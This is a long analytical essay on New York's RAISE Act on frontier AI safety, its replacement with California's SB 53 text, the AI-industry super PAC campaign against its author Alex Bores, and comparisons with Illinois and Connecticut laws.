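SB 53 made a veto less likely. Newsom had shown that a Democratic governor of a technology state could sign a law on catastrophic AI risk, and most large developers would already be obeying his. A similar law in New York would therefore add little to their obligations, and signing it would do little to harm Hochul's relations with them. On 8 December, the day before she sent her proposal, a prediction market cited in *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* gave the bill an 80 per cent chance of becoming law in some form, including a heavily weakened one. Hochul was still willing to reject technology bills she disliked, and that month she vetoed one on health information privacy.

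California's SB 53 also supplied the text that replaced the sponsors' bill. By December, Hochul's lawyers had a complete statute that the companies had come to accept. If she had called up the RAISE Act in July, her lawyers would have had to write an alternative themselves or edit the June bill clause by clause, and more of that bill might have survived. She might also have vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

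California's companies had also helped shape that statute. According to San Francisco Public Press, late amendments to SB 53 cut its fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections, loosened its reporting rules and removed outside audits after lobbyists complained. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. Some of the industry's influence on New York's law therefore came from lobbying in Sacramento months earlier, which would not appear in New York's disclosure records.

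Safety groups were also among the sponsors of California's SB 53, so people worried about AI catastrophe had helped write both texts that Hochul was choosing between. She chose SB 53's, which California's governor had already signed.

### "Watered down" and "beyond SB 53"

City & State called the result watered down. San Francisco Public Press found that the amendment was about a 95 per cent match for California's text and judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. Newsom claimed credit, telling his legislature in January that New York had "adopted our approach".

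The sponsors, Bores and Gounardes, described the outcome as a victory. Bores said they had shown that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", and Gounardes claimed the law was "the strongest law in the country".

The two verdicts compare the law with different texts. In the New York State Senate's press release on the signing, the sponsors say the law "increases fines to $3 million" for repeat violations. That is an increase over SB 53 but a 90 per cent cut from the bill that passed in June.

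The Act is plainly "watered down" from the June bill. It lost the release ban, early warning of stolen weights, and coverage of developers without much revenue, which were the provisions that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe. Bores is also right about how the Act compares with SB 53, though by a small margin. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, its wording is firmer, and its regulator can add rules later, perhaps including one that requires reports of stolen weights. Gounardes's claim is more doubtful, because California protects whistleblowers in AI companies and New York's Act does not.

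Gounardes was less triumphant by January, when he told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to reporting. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," he said, and he intended to try again.

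## The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

While Hochul's office was still deciding what to do with the RAISE Act, its author, Alex Bores, became the first target of Leading the Future, a new super PAC for the AI industry. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in the middle of Manhattan, where Jerrold Nadler was retiring after 34 years. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores recalls learning by telephone on 16 November 2025 that the group had made him its main enemy and would spend "millions" to beat him. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 by four points.

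### Who founded and funded Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025, two months after the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, runs it with Josh Vlasto, a Democrat who has worked for Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used to attack its critics in 2024. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* describes Leading the Future and its affiliates as a copy of that campaign, with many of the same people. One affiliate, Think Big, spends in Democratic races and another, American Mission, in Republican ones. A nonprofit arm, Build American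 AI, campaigns on policy.

The best-known donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* attributed $50 million to the two investors and another $50 million to Brockman, though those sums were probably pledges. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which draws on The Intercept's analysis of federal records, Brockman and his wife have given $25 million, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. More followed in 2026. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity also contributed.

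The group says it wants one national set of AI rules and will support candidates of either party who agree. *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (Los Angeles Times, February 2026) reported that the group planned to spend up to $125 million that year on advertisements about whatever voters cared about, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Its first advertisement for a Republican, Chris Gober of Texas, called him a "Trump Conservative" and did not mention AI.

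### The advertisements against Bores

The first advertisement against Bores was about AI. It appeared in the same week of December as Hochul's proposal to replace his bill, and Think Big's first ad purchase cost $118,350. According to Popular Information, Think Big accused him in the advertisement of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, which would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. Think Big also claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud, were backing him, which Popular Information called inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety among other causes, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

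In January Think Big shifted its attacks to Bores's work, before he entered politics, at Palantir, whose software helps Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) carry out deportations. A television and digital advertisement, on which City & State (2026) recorded spending of $326,000, accused him of building and selling the technology behind the deportations. Manhattan Democrats were much more likely to object to that than to a law about AI safety plans. Bores says he left Palantir in 2019 because of its work for ICE. News Ghana's *Big Tech Pours US$125 Million Into Race Against AI Watchdog Candidate* pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was also helping to pay for the campaign against Bores.

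Bores's lawyers sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory, but the group did not back down. Such a letter has little legal force by itself. An American politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it, and few courts could settle that before a June primary. The letter did get Bores's account of why he left Palantir into the news, which may have been its main use.

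By June the campaign included cable, streaming, digital advertising and direct mail. Think Big spent $70,738 on mail against Bores on 15 June, eight days before the vote, according to Citation Needed's list of purchases.

### Leading the Future's own case

Moffatt and Vlasto accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back AI jobs and innovation across the country. The argument is that a company cannot easily build one model for New York and another for Texas, so a strict law in one large state becomes a national law that nobody outside that state voted for. Their spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told the Los Angeles Times that they supported ways of protecting consumers "without ceding America's technological future to extreme ideological gatekeepers". The RAISE Act's sponsors also preferred a federal standard.

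A spokesperson for the group also told Janssen (2026), in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount to Tank This NY*, that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war by putting $21 million behind Bores.

This defence is partly right. The groups supporting Bores outspent Think Big by a wide margin. Leading the Future also isn't a Republican front, because the main beneficiaries of its spending up to June were Democrats, including Representative Ritchie Torres of the Bronx.

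But Leading the Future started first. It launched in August 2025, named Bores as a target in November and was airing ads in December. Anthropic announced its first donation to the other side in February 2026. Leading the Future's version of a national framework would also remove state laws. Build American AI opposes state rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. Whether that counts as opposing regulation depends on how strict the federal rules would be, and Congress had not passed any.

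Bores describes the motive differently, writing that the group's founders said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with his campaign, told Janssen the message to Congress was that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". Both had reason to make the motive sound dramatic. Still, Bores was a state legislator with one frontier AI law to his name, and Think Big opposed no other candidate in the election. It is hard to explain why it spent more than $8 million on one House primary unless it wanted other politicians to notice.

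### The money behind Bores

People worried about AI catastrophe were raising money for Bores before Leading the Future named him. On 20 October 2025, the day Bores most needed donations, Eric Neyman published *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* on LessWrong. He estimated that an extra $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He warned readers that political donations are public and might affect their careers, and provided a link that would show Bores the money came from someone who cared about AI safety. In *Epistemic spot check*, another writer praised him for publishing a calculation and set out to check it.

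Neyman's figure was for the first dollars of a little-known campaign and can't be extended to the roughly $19 million that super PACs later spent for Bores. At $85,000 per percentage point, that sum would have raised his chances by more than 200 points.

AI company employees also gave money to support Bores. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 contributions from Anthropic staff ($186,000), 30 from Google staff ($73,800) and 21 from OpenAI staff ($57,500), although OpenAI's president was funding the campaign against him. A small super PAC, Dream NYC, existed only to support Bores. Of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March, Transformer traced $290,000 to an Anthropic employee and $100,000 to an employee of the trading firm Jane Street.

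Much larger sums came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action supports disclosure rules for AI developers and wants to keep state laws in force until federal ones are strong enough to replace them. Anthropic pledged it $20 million in February 2026, and by September, according to Scripps News, the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. An allied super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, bought the advertisements for Bores. Anthropic has said that its February donation could not be used for election advertising. This restriction has less effect in practice than in the accounts, because a donation that covers a group's other costs leaves more of its other money for advertisements.

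Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, joined on Bores's side in the last week. *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026) reports that its funders included the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party and other progressive organisations. It had raised $5 million and spent $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires trying to stop Bores. These donors were more like the unions and parents' groups that had supported the RAISE Act than like Neyman's readers. They objected to the industry's political power, and a law about catastrophic risk had led them to support Bores too.

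### Reconciling the totals

Figures in news reports for the spending against Bores range from $5.7 million to more than $8 million, mainly because reporters checked the records on different days. Super PACs must report large purchases to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two, so the total rose with each filing. Think Big's February filing, the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), gives a running total of $1.22 million. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a page compiled from FEC records on 1 December, has the highest and latest figure.

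| When | Think Big's spending against Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2026 | $1.22 million | FEC |
| Early June | $4.17 million | Transformer |
| 10 June | $6.46 million | FEC |
| 23 June, the day of the vote | Over $7 million | Janssen |
| 1 December | $8.16 million | Transformer |

By these figures, Think Big spent about half of the money in June. The final total was 43 per cent of everything it spent on the 2026 elections, and nearly six times what it spent on any other candidate. Almost all of Think Big's funds came from Leading the Future, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway gave $500,000.

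The figures for spending in support of Bores differ because they cover different groups. Janssen's $10 million is for Public First Action alone, and The Intercept later put that group's total at about $13.2 million. The Verge Today (2026) gives $19.4 million for all the pro-Bores super PACs with technology money behind them, including one connected to a donor who had nothing to do with Anthropic. Leading the Future's figure of $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs" is a little higher, perhaps because it counts groups such as Guardrails Alliance. (The label "dark money" is loose, since super PACs must name their donors. It fits the nonprofits on both sides better.)

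Published totals for the whole race differ. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* gives $27 million in super PAC spending, while Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, gives more than $40 million in outside money. Think Big's $8.2 million and the $19.4 million spent for Bores add up to $27.6 million, so the lower total probably covers only the fight over AI and leaves out the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent to support another candidate.

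### The result

Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the west side of the district, won the primary with 39 per cent of the vote, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Bores had 35 per cent and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, had 10. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decided the seat, and Lasher won it in November.

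Lasher had not run against AI regulation. He was in the Assembly when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with no Democrat voting against it. Our Town Downtown described his main theme as restoring confidence in the Democratic Party and Bores's as reining in AI companies. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act as a senator, attended Lasher's victory party. Think Big reported no spending in support of Lasher, so it seems to have wanted Bores to lose regardless of who won.

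### Whether the campaign shaped the December text

Leading the Future named Bores as a target in mid-November, 23 days before Hochul sent her proposal to the legislature, so the threat came early enough to influence her. Bores says that about three weeks after the first call, the group promised to spend at least $10 million, which would be a day or two before the proposal.

There is little sign that the super PAC campaign weakened the bill. A month before anyone named Bores as a target, insiders already expected Hochul to weaken it, and the terms became stricter in the days after the first advertisement.

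The pattern of spending also suggests that Leading the Future's main aim was to beat Bores, whatever happened to the bill. It had spent around $120,000 on advertisements by the time Hochul signed. It spent about 98 per cent of the money after that, when the release ban was already gone and the legislature had agreed to the governor's terms. If the group had been threatening to spend the money to get a weaker law, it had no reason to spend it after getting one.

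Its donors also had more direct ways to reach the governor. Conway, for example, had held a fundraiser for Hochul. She was facing re-election in 2026 and would presumably have paid more attention to that than to an advertisement about Bores's congressional primary.

The chance that the super PAC changed any clause of the final law is probably below one in ten. Most of that chance is the possibility that Hochul saw a $100 million fund and wondered whether it would target her next.

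### Whether it cost Bores the seat

Bores lost by four points after his opponents had spent $8.2 million attacking him. If the advertisements moved slightly more than two voters in a hundred from Bores to Lasher, they decided the election. An effect of that size is quite plausible, because primary voters cannot rely on party labels and many would have known little about a two-term Assembly member.

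But the attack also helped Bores. In November, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the super PAC went after him, and that the attention boosted his campaign. By April, Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026) counted him among four candidates leading in polls, fundraising and press coverage. That month, Neyman wrote in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that he thought a very close result was more likely than he had in October. Bores finished well ahead of two candidates who were far more famous than he had been in the autumn: Schlossberg and George Conway, the former Republican known for attacking Trump.

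Some of that rise would have happened anyway, since Bores had a record that donors cared about. The rest came from the fight with Leading the Future. Jewish Insider credits the AI-linked super PACs with helping to raise his profile, and Bores wrote that he welcomed the spending as a kind of credential.

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, the retiring congressman, for whom he had once worked, endorsed him on 9 February. So did Governor Hochul, whose first policy director he had been. Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher and Think Big's $8.2 million against Bores together about equalled outside spending in support of Bores. The district has more Jewish voters than any other, and Israel took up much of the debate. Lasher called himself a proud Zionist, though Jewish Insider thought the main candidates largely agreed on Israel. The district's Democrats are also closer to the party's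 centre than their neighbours. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* (2026), a May survey, found that 66 per cent of them approved of the left-wing mayor, Zohran Mamdani, compared with 78 and 79 per cent in two nearby districts.

The chance that the super PAC campaign as a whole cost Bores the seat is perhaps one in eight. If Leading the Future had ignored him, he would most likely have lost by more. He might have had a one in three chance of winning if the advertisements had never run but he had kept all the fame and money that the fight brought him. That scenario is unrealistic, because Public First Action existed to answer Leading the Future, and much of his publicity came from being Leading the Future's target.

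The campaign could still have been a good use of the industry's money. Leading the Future may have expected Bores, as the author of the best-known AI safety law outside California, to grow stronger whether or not it attacked him. In that case its mistake, if it made one, was naming him so early.

### Whether it deterred other legislators

Before the vote, Bores predicted that his defeat would send "a chilling effect" into every statehouse and congressional office. He also said that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. If true, that would be the most direct evidence of deterrence so far, but Bores was using the claim to ask for votes and money. Party leaders might have given that advice for other reasons, such as wanting donations from the technology industry or thinking that voters cared more about rent.

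Deterrence is hard to observe because it mostly consists of bills that nobody introduces. The votes since the campaign began provide a little evidence. New York's legislature passed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, a month after Think Big's spending against its author had reached $1.2 million. But the two sides had agreed on that text in December, so voting for it did not require courage. Most state legislatures had finished work for the year by the time Bores lost. Their 2027 sessions and the new Congress, which meets in January, will be a better test.

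Other politicians' behaviour is evidence against a strong effect. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in the same election. He was the obvious next target, yet Think Big reported no spending against him, while Public First Action's network spent about $3.5 million to support him. *Data centres to deepfakes*, by Birnbaum and Allison, reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia made AI a central part of his re-election campaign and said it would be hard to invent a better bogeyman than AI.

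Bores also became more sought after once he had lost. In September he launched a nonprofit, Who Decides, to help Democrats agree on AI policy, and had raised $10 million for it. He told Gioino that seven likely presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Sixteen members of Congress had done so in a single week, though that was the week after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned over safety. All of them were Democrats. Meeting Bores is much less risky for a politician than sponsoring a bill, and Coxon's resignation explains the sixteen calls better than the primary does. But members of Congress who feared the industry's money would have had good reason to avoid its best-known enemy.

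The November elections can't show what attacks like the one on Bores would have done in close races, because the super PACs mostly stayed out of those races. HR NEWS reports that the two big AI super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept says the industry cut back because it saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Primaries are also a better use of money, since a few million dollars can decide who holds a safe seat for twenty years.

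Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, took the opposite view, telling Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would bring results in the new Congress. He may prove right about the members the network helped elect. Think Big supported sixteen Democrats, among them Torres, Joseph Morelle and Yvette Clarke of New York, and members who feel indebted to a group may be more useful to it than members who fear it.

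The campaign will probably deter some state legislators from sponsoring frontier AI bills, especially those in marginal seats who lack the advantages Bores had, which were rich supporters in the AI companies, a safe Democratic district and a degree in computer science. They might see that he lost despite $19 million of help. They might also notice that he went from obscurity to second place, and that New York's law survived. The public evidence doesn't show which of these lessons legislators have drawn, but anyone hoping to run for Congress now knows that sponsoring a strict AI bill can draw heavy spending against them.

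### Whether the spending is a cost of the Act

Leading the Future would almost certainly have existed without the RAISE Act. Its founders were copying Fairshake, which had shown in 2024 that an industry could punish its critics in elections, and they wanted to stop state AI laws in general. Andreessen Horowitz had already fought SB 1047, and California was close to passing SB 53 when the group launched. By September 2026 the group had spent money in 36 House and Senate races. The $8.2 million spent against Bores was about 6.5 per cent of the $125 million the network had raised.

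The RAISE Act made Bores the first target of Leading the Future. Without it, he would have been a little-known Assembly member with some AI bills, and neither the super PAC nor Neyman would have had much reason to notice him. The industry would probably have spent the money against someone else, or on more advertisements for its allies. Its total spending would have changed very little.

The real cost fell on Bores's allies, who could have spent their $19.4 million on other candidates, lobbying in other states or research. Much of that can fairly be counted as a cost of the Act, but not all of it, because the donors were not obliged to respond and would have had no race to spend in if Bores had stayed in Albany. Gounardes, who sponsored the same law, does not appear among Think Big's targets. The expense came from the Act combined with Bores's run for Congress, which was a separate decision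 that depended on Nadler's retirement.

The spending also gave the safety movement a network that could support Wiener and others later in the year, and it made one state's AI law a national story, which no hearing in Albany could have done. It is doubtful that these gains were worth $19 million, since the money did not win the seat. But most of the donors would probably have spent it on AI politics anyway, so counting the whole sum as a cost of the RAISE Act would overstate what the law cost its supporters.

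## What New York would probably have enacted without the bill's authors

If Alex Bores had never written a bill, New York would most likely have copied California's SB 53, perhaps a year later and without the 72-hour reporting deadline. If he had written it but no safety groups had been active in New York, the state would probably have nearly the law it has now. With no safety-motivated drafters or groups in New York or California, New York would probably have had no law on frontier models at the end of 2026. These judgements rest on what else New York enacted, what else its legislators proposed, and what happened in states without a legislator like Bores.

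### New York's other AI laws

Apart from the RAISE Act, New York's legislature approved at least seven measures on AI in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Route | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI companions must say they are not human and refer suicidal users to help | 2025 state budget | Self-harm and deception |
| Crime of making sexual images of minors with AI | 2025 state budget | Sexual exploitation of children |
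| Businesses must give notice when they set prices using personal data | 2025 law | Hidden price discrimination |
| Advertisers must disclose synthetic performers | Signed December 2025 | Misleading advertising |
| Limits on using dead people's likenesses to sell products | Signed December 2025 | Commercial exploitation |
| Rules for state and local bodies that use AI and automated hiring tools | Enacted by March 2026 | Unchecked use of AI in government |
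| Limits on chatbots that talk to minors | Passed June 2026, then sent to Hochul | Self-harm and emotional dependence |

Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced the companion rules in two 2024 bills, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget*. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) reported that Hochul worked with lawmakers to put the rules in the budget, along with a provision criminalizing sexual deepfakes of minors. Berman and Oberfield describe the two advertising laws, and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the law on government bodies. The National Retail Federation has challenged the pricing law on free speech grounds, and a federal appeals court is hearing the case.

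Gonzalez and Bores sponsored the chatbot bill together. They developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and child safety groups, according to Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously despite opposition from business groups. Bores presented it as a way to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame a chatbot for his suicide.

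All seven concern harms that a legislator could illustrate with a victim, such as a grieving family, an unemployed actor or an overcharged shopper. None is about weapons, mass casualties or loss of control over a model. Bores told Tech Brew that catastrophic risk was "not really being addressed elsewhere", and New York's record supports his claim.

In 2026 the Senate also again passed Gonzalez's bill on discrimination and sent it to the Assembly in June. There is no public sign that Hochul's office was drafting rules for frontier models before the RAISE Act reached her, though she made reining in large technology companies a theme of her re-election campaign.

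### An older bill on dangerous AI

Another New York legislator proposed rules for dangerous AI systems before Bores did. On 27 October 2023, about three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (New York State Assembly, 2023). It would have required operators of "high-risk" systems to get a state licence, keep logs for ten years, open their source code to inspection, and have controls that could stop the system "safely and indefinitely". It would also have banned some systems, including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and made it a felony to operate one knowingly.

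Vanel shared some of the worries behind the RAISE Act. He wrote in his findings that certain uses of AI carry so great a risk of "becoming uncontainable" that the state should prevent their creation. But he defined an "uncontained" system as one whose code so many people had copied that nobody could control its use. This definition is closer to the argument over open-source models than to the fear of a model escaping from its developer.

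His bill had no computing threshold, and its "high-risk" category covered medical diagnosis, vehicles, credit scoring, targeted advertising and government decisions. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and advertisers would have had reason to fight it. Its list of banned uses resembles the one in the European Union's AI Act, which also prohibits subliminal manipulation.

The bill stayed in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023). Vanel tried again with three colleagues in January 2025, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025). The same committee approved the RAISE Act that May, but Vanel's proposal has not become law. So a New York legislator could worry about uncontrollable AI without being prompted by SB 1047, but his bill was much broader and much harder to pass.

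### Frontier bills in other states

Legislators in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, a review by Engine, a group that advocates for startups. Very few addressed catastrophic risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the number at a handful each session. The table lists the states other than California and New York with the clearest examples of such bills. It draws partly on *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's survey from early in the session.

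| State | Bill | Relation to the California and New York texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Combines both and adds annual audits | Enacted July 2026 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Uses their thresholds, but only to protect whistleblowers | Enacted 2026 |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630 | Reproduces SB 53 | Introduced |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | Closer to the original RAISE Act, with audits | Introduced |
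| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Adds duties to protect children | Introduced |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 | Adds duties to protect children | Introduced |
| Utah | HB 286 | Adds duties to protect children | Introduced |

Sarah Lightner, who introduced the Michigan bill in 2025, is a Republican. The Carnegie Endowment noted that her bill combined disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside audits. Her bill and the ones in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah suggest that a frontier bill can appeal to politicians very unlike Bores, especially when it also protects children.

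Connecticut's law is the work of Senator James Maroney, who had spent several years trying to pass a broad AI law. The bill passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). It has 39 sections, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists chatbots, hiring tools, social media and layoff notices among its subjects. The frontier part protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to set up internal channels for such reports, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) explains. It does not require developers to publish a safety framework. Maroney's drafters took the definition of "catastrophic risk" almost unchanged from the other states but used it only for these reporting provisions.

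### What Illinois took from New York

Illinois is the only state besides California and New York with a full frontier AI law. Its law, SB 315, began in January 2025 as a technical change to a law on predatory lending, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois legislators often keep such bills in reserve. A Senate amendment later replaced the text with frontier AI rules, and the Senate passed them on 21 May 2026 with five votes against, all from Republicans. The House approved the bill unanimously that month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

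Two Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, sponsored the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which drew on two existing models. The table compares the act with both, taking New York's terms from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
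| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reasonable belief starts the clock | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership statement and shared fees | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail" how it "handles" each subject | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
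| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| General power to add reporting rules | No | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Illinois plainly copied from New York as well as California. Its rule for when the reporting clock starts uses the "reasonable belief" wording that Bores and Gounardes had saved in their talks with Hochul. Its section on ownership statements is almost identical to New York's, including the $1,000 daily penalty and the requirement to name anyone who owns 5 per cent of a private developer.

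But Illinois's drafters used California's looser wording for safety frameworks instead of New York's and, unlike New York, did not give their agency a general power to demand more information.

The audits are Illinois's main addition. Every year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, including whether it follows its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must report any material departures from the rules, and must assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of it.

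In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, policy director of Secure AI, says that a company can pass one of these audits by doing everything its plan promised, even if the plan was inadequate and the model is still dangerous. California's looser wording makes this problem worse because a vague promise gives an auditor little to check.

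Some accounts wrongly trace Illinois's audit requirement to New York law. Bores removed audits from the New York bill before the June 2025 vote, and the final law requires none. Yet the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says New York initially passed a similar requirement and then dropped it after industry pressure, and Dougherty says New York requires a single audit. The idea may instead have reached Illinois through the advocates who had wanted audits in both earlier states.

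Trade groups argued in Illinois, as they had successfully in Albany, that there were no agreed standards or certified auditors. They lost, probably because the industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill, though OpenAI had opposed similar efforts before. An OpenAI representative told a Senate committee in April that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could set a national direction, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". The 2028 start date also gave auditors time to prepare.

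### Why the comparison proves little

Illinois passed a frontier AI law without Bores, but this is weak evidence that New York would have done the same. Illinois's law contains Bores's words, and OpenAI's support for it depended partly on New York having already matched California. Statisticians call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in the nineteenth century that societies which borrow customs from one another are not separate pieces of evidence.

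The other states have the same weakness. The enacted laws all use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and the people involved overlap. Wisor helped shape the Illinois bill, and his organisation had formally sponsored SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three full laws amount to a national standard in practice, as their supporters intended. The laws are closer to a single shared policy than to independent decisions by three states.

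The comparison does show how easy it is to find a sponsor once a model text exists, and that no single legislator was essential in Illinois. Besides SB 315, Illinois legislators filed at least five frontier bills in the 2026 session. One was an earlier bill by Didech that combined frontier safety with child protection and audits. Another, by Senator Bill Cunningham, would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026)).

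### Without Bores

Without Bores, California's two bills would have happened as they did, and the safety groups would still have been looking for a sponsor in Albany. They might have found one for a version of SB 1047 in 2025, but a bill that strict would have needed someone willing to defend its details against the industry. Finding a sponsor would have become much easier after September 2025, because SB 53 had been signed and was acceptable to the largest companies. Gounardes, Gonzalez or Vanel could have quickly introduced a copy.

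New York would most likely have enacted its own version of SB 53, signed in December of 2026 or 2027. A bill introduced in January 2026 could have passed by June, but new bills often need a second session, and Albany's AI work that spring was about chatbots and discrimination. Enactment seems slightly less likely than not by the end of 2026 and clearly more likely than not by the end of 2027, since Illinois would also have acted by then.

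Bores's head start mattered less than the dates of his bill suggest. Illinois's legislators took up the subject about a year after New York's, yet most of Illinois's law takes effect on the same day as New York's, 1 January 2027. If New York had instead copied another state's law and the governor had signed it in December 2026, it could have taken effect within months of the real law. A copy signed a year later would probably have taken effect in 2028.

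A New York copy of California's law would have been weaker in several ways. It would probably have had California's 15-day deadline and looser framework wording, and no office with the power to add rules unless Hochul wanted one for her own reasons. It might have protected whistleblowers better, and a sponsor who waited until 2027 might also have copied Illinois's audit requirement. But Illinois would have had less reason to choose a 72-hour deadline without a New York law to borrow from, so that deadline might not exist anywhere.

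The strongest rival view is that New York would have enacted nothing on frontier models, or only a small part of a frontier bill. The seven other measures show what its legislators cared about, and Vanel's proposal made no progress. Most states with frontier bills have not passed them. Connecticut may be the best guide to a New York without Bores. Maroney, like Gonzalez, cared mainly about AI's effects on ordinary people, and he kept only the whistleblower section. Gonzalez might well have done the same in a broad bill of her own.

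That view is serious, but it underrates how New York differs from most other states. New York has many technology companies, and its governor wanted its AI rules to match California's. The groups that had sponsored SB 53 also had good reason to make New York their next target.

A less common view is that Hochul would have copied SB 53 on her own initiative, perhaps in the budget she proposed in January 2026, as she had with the companion rules in 2025. If so, Bores did not speed anything up. This is possible, but nobody has produced a draft, speech or staff memo that points to it.

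Massachusetts is the best future test, because its bill is a direct copy of SB 53 in a Democratic state with a large technology industry. If the bill is still stuck at the end of 2027, copying is harder than it looks and Bores mattered more. The advocacy groups' records could also help. If they showed that Encode or its allies approached other Albany legislators in 2024 and were turned down, Bores would look much less replaceable. He would look more replaceable if they showed that a second legislator had offered to sponsor the bill.

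### Without organised safety groups in New York

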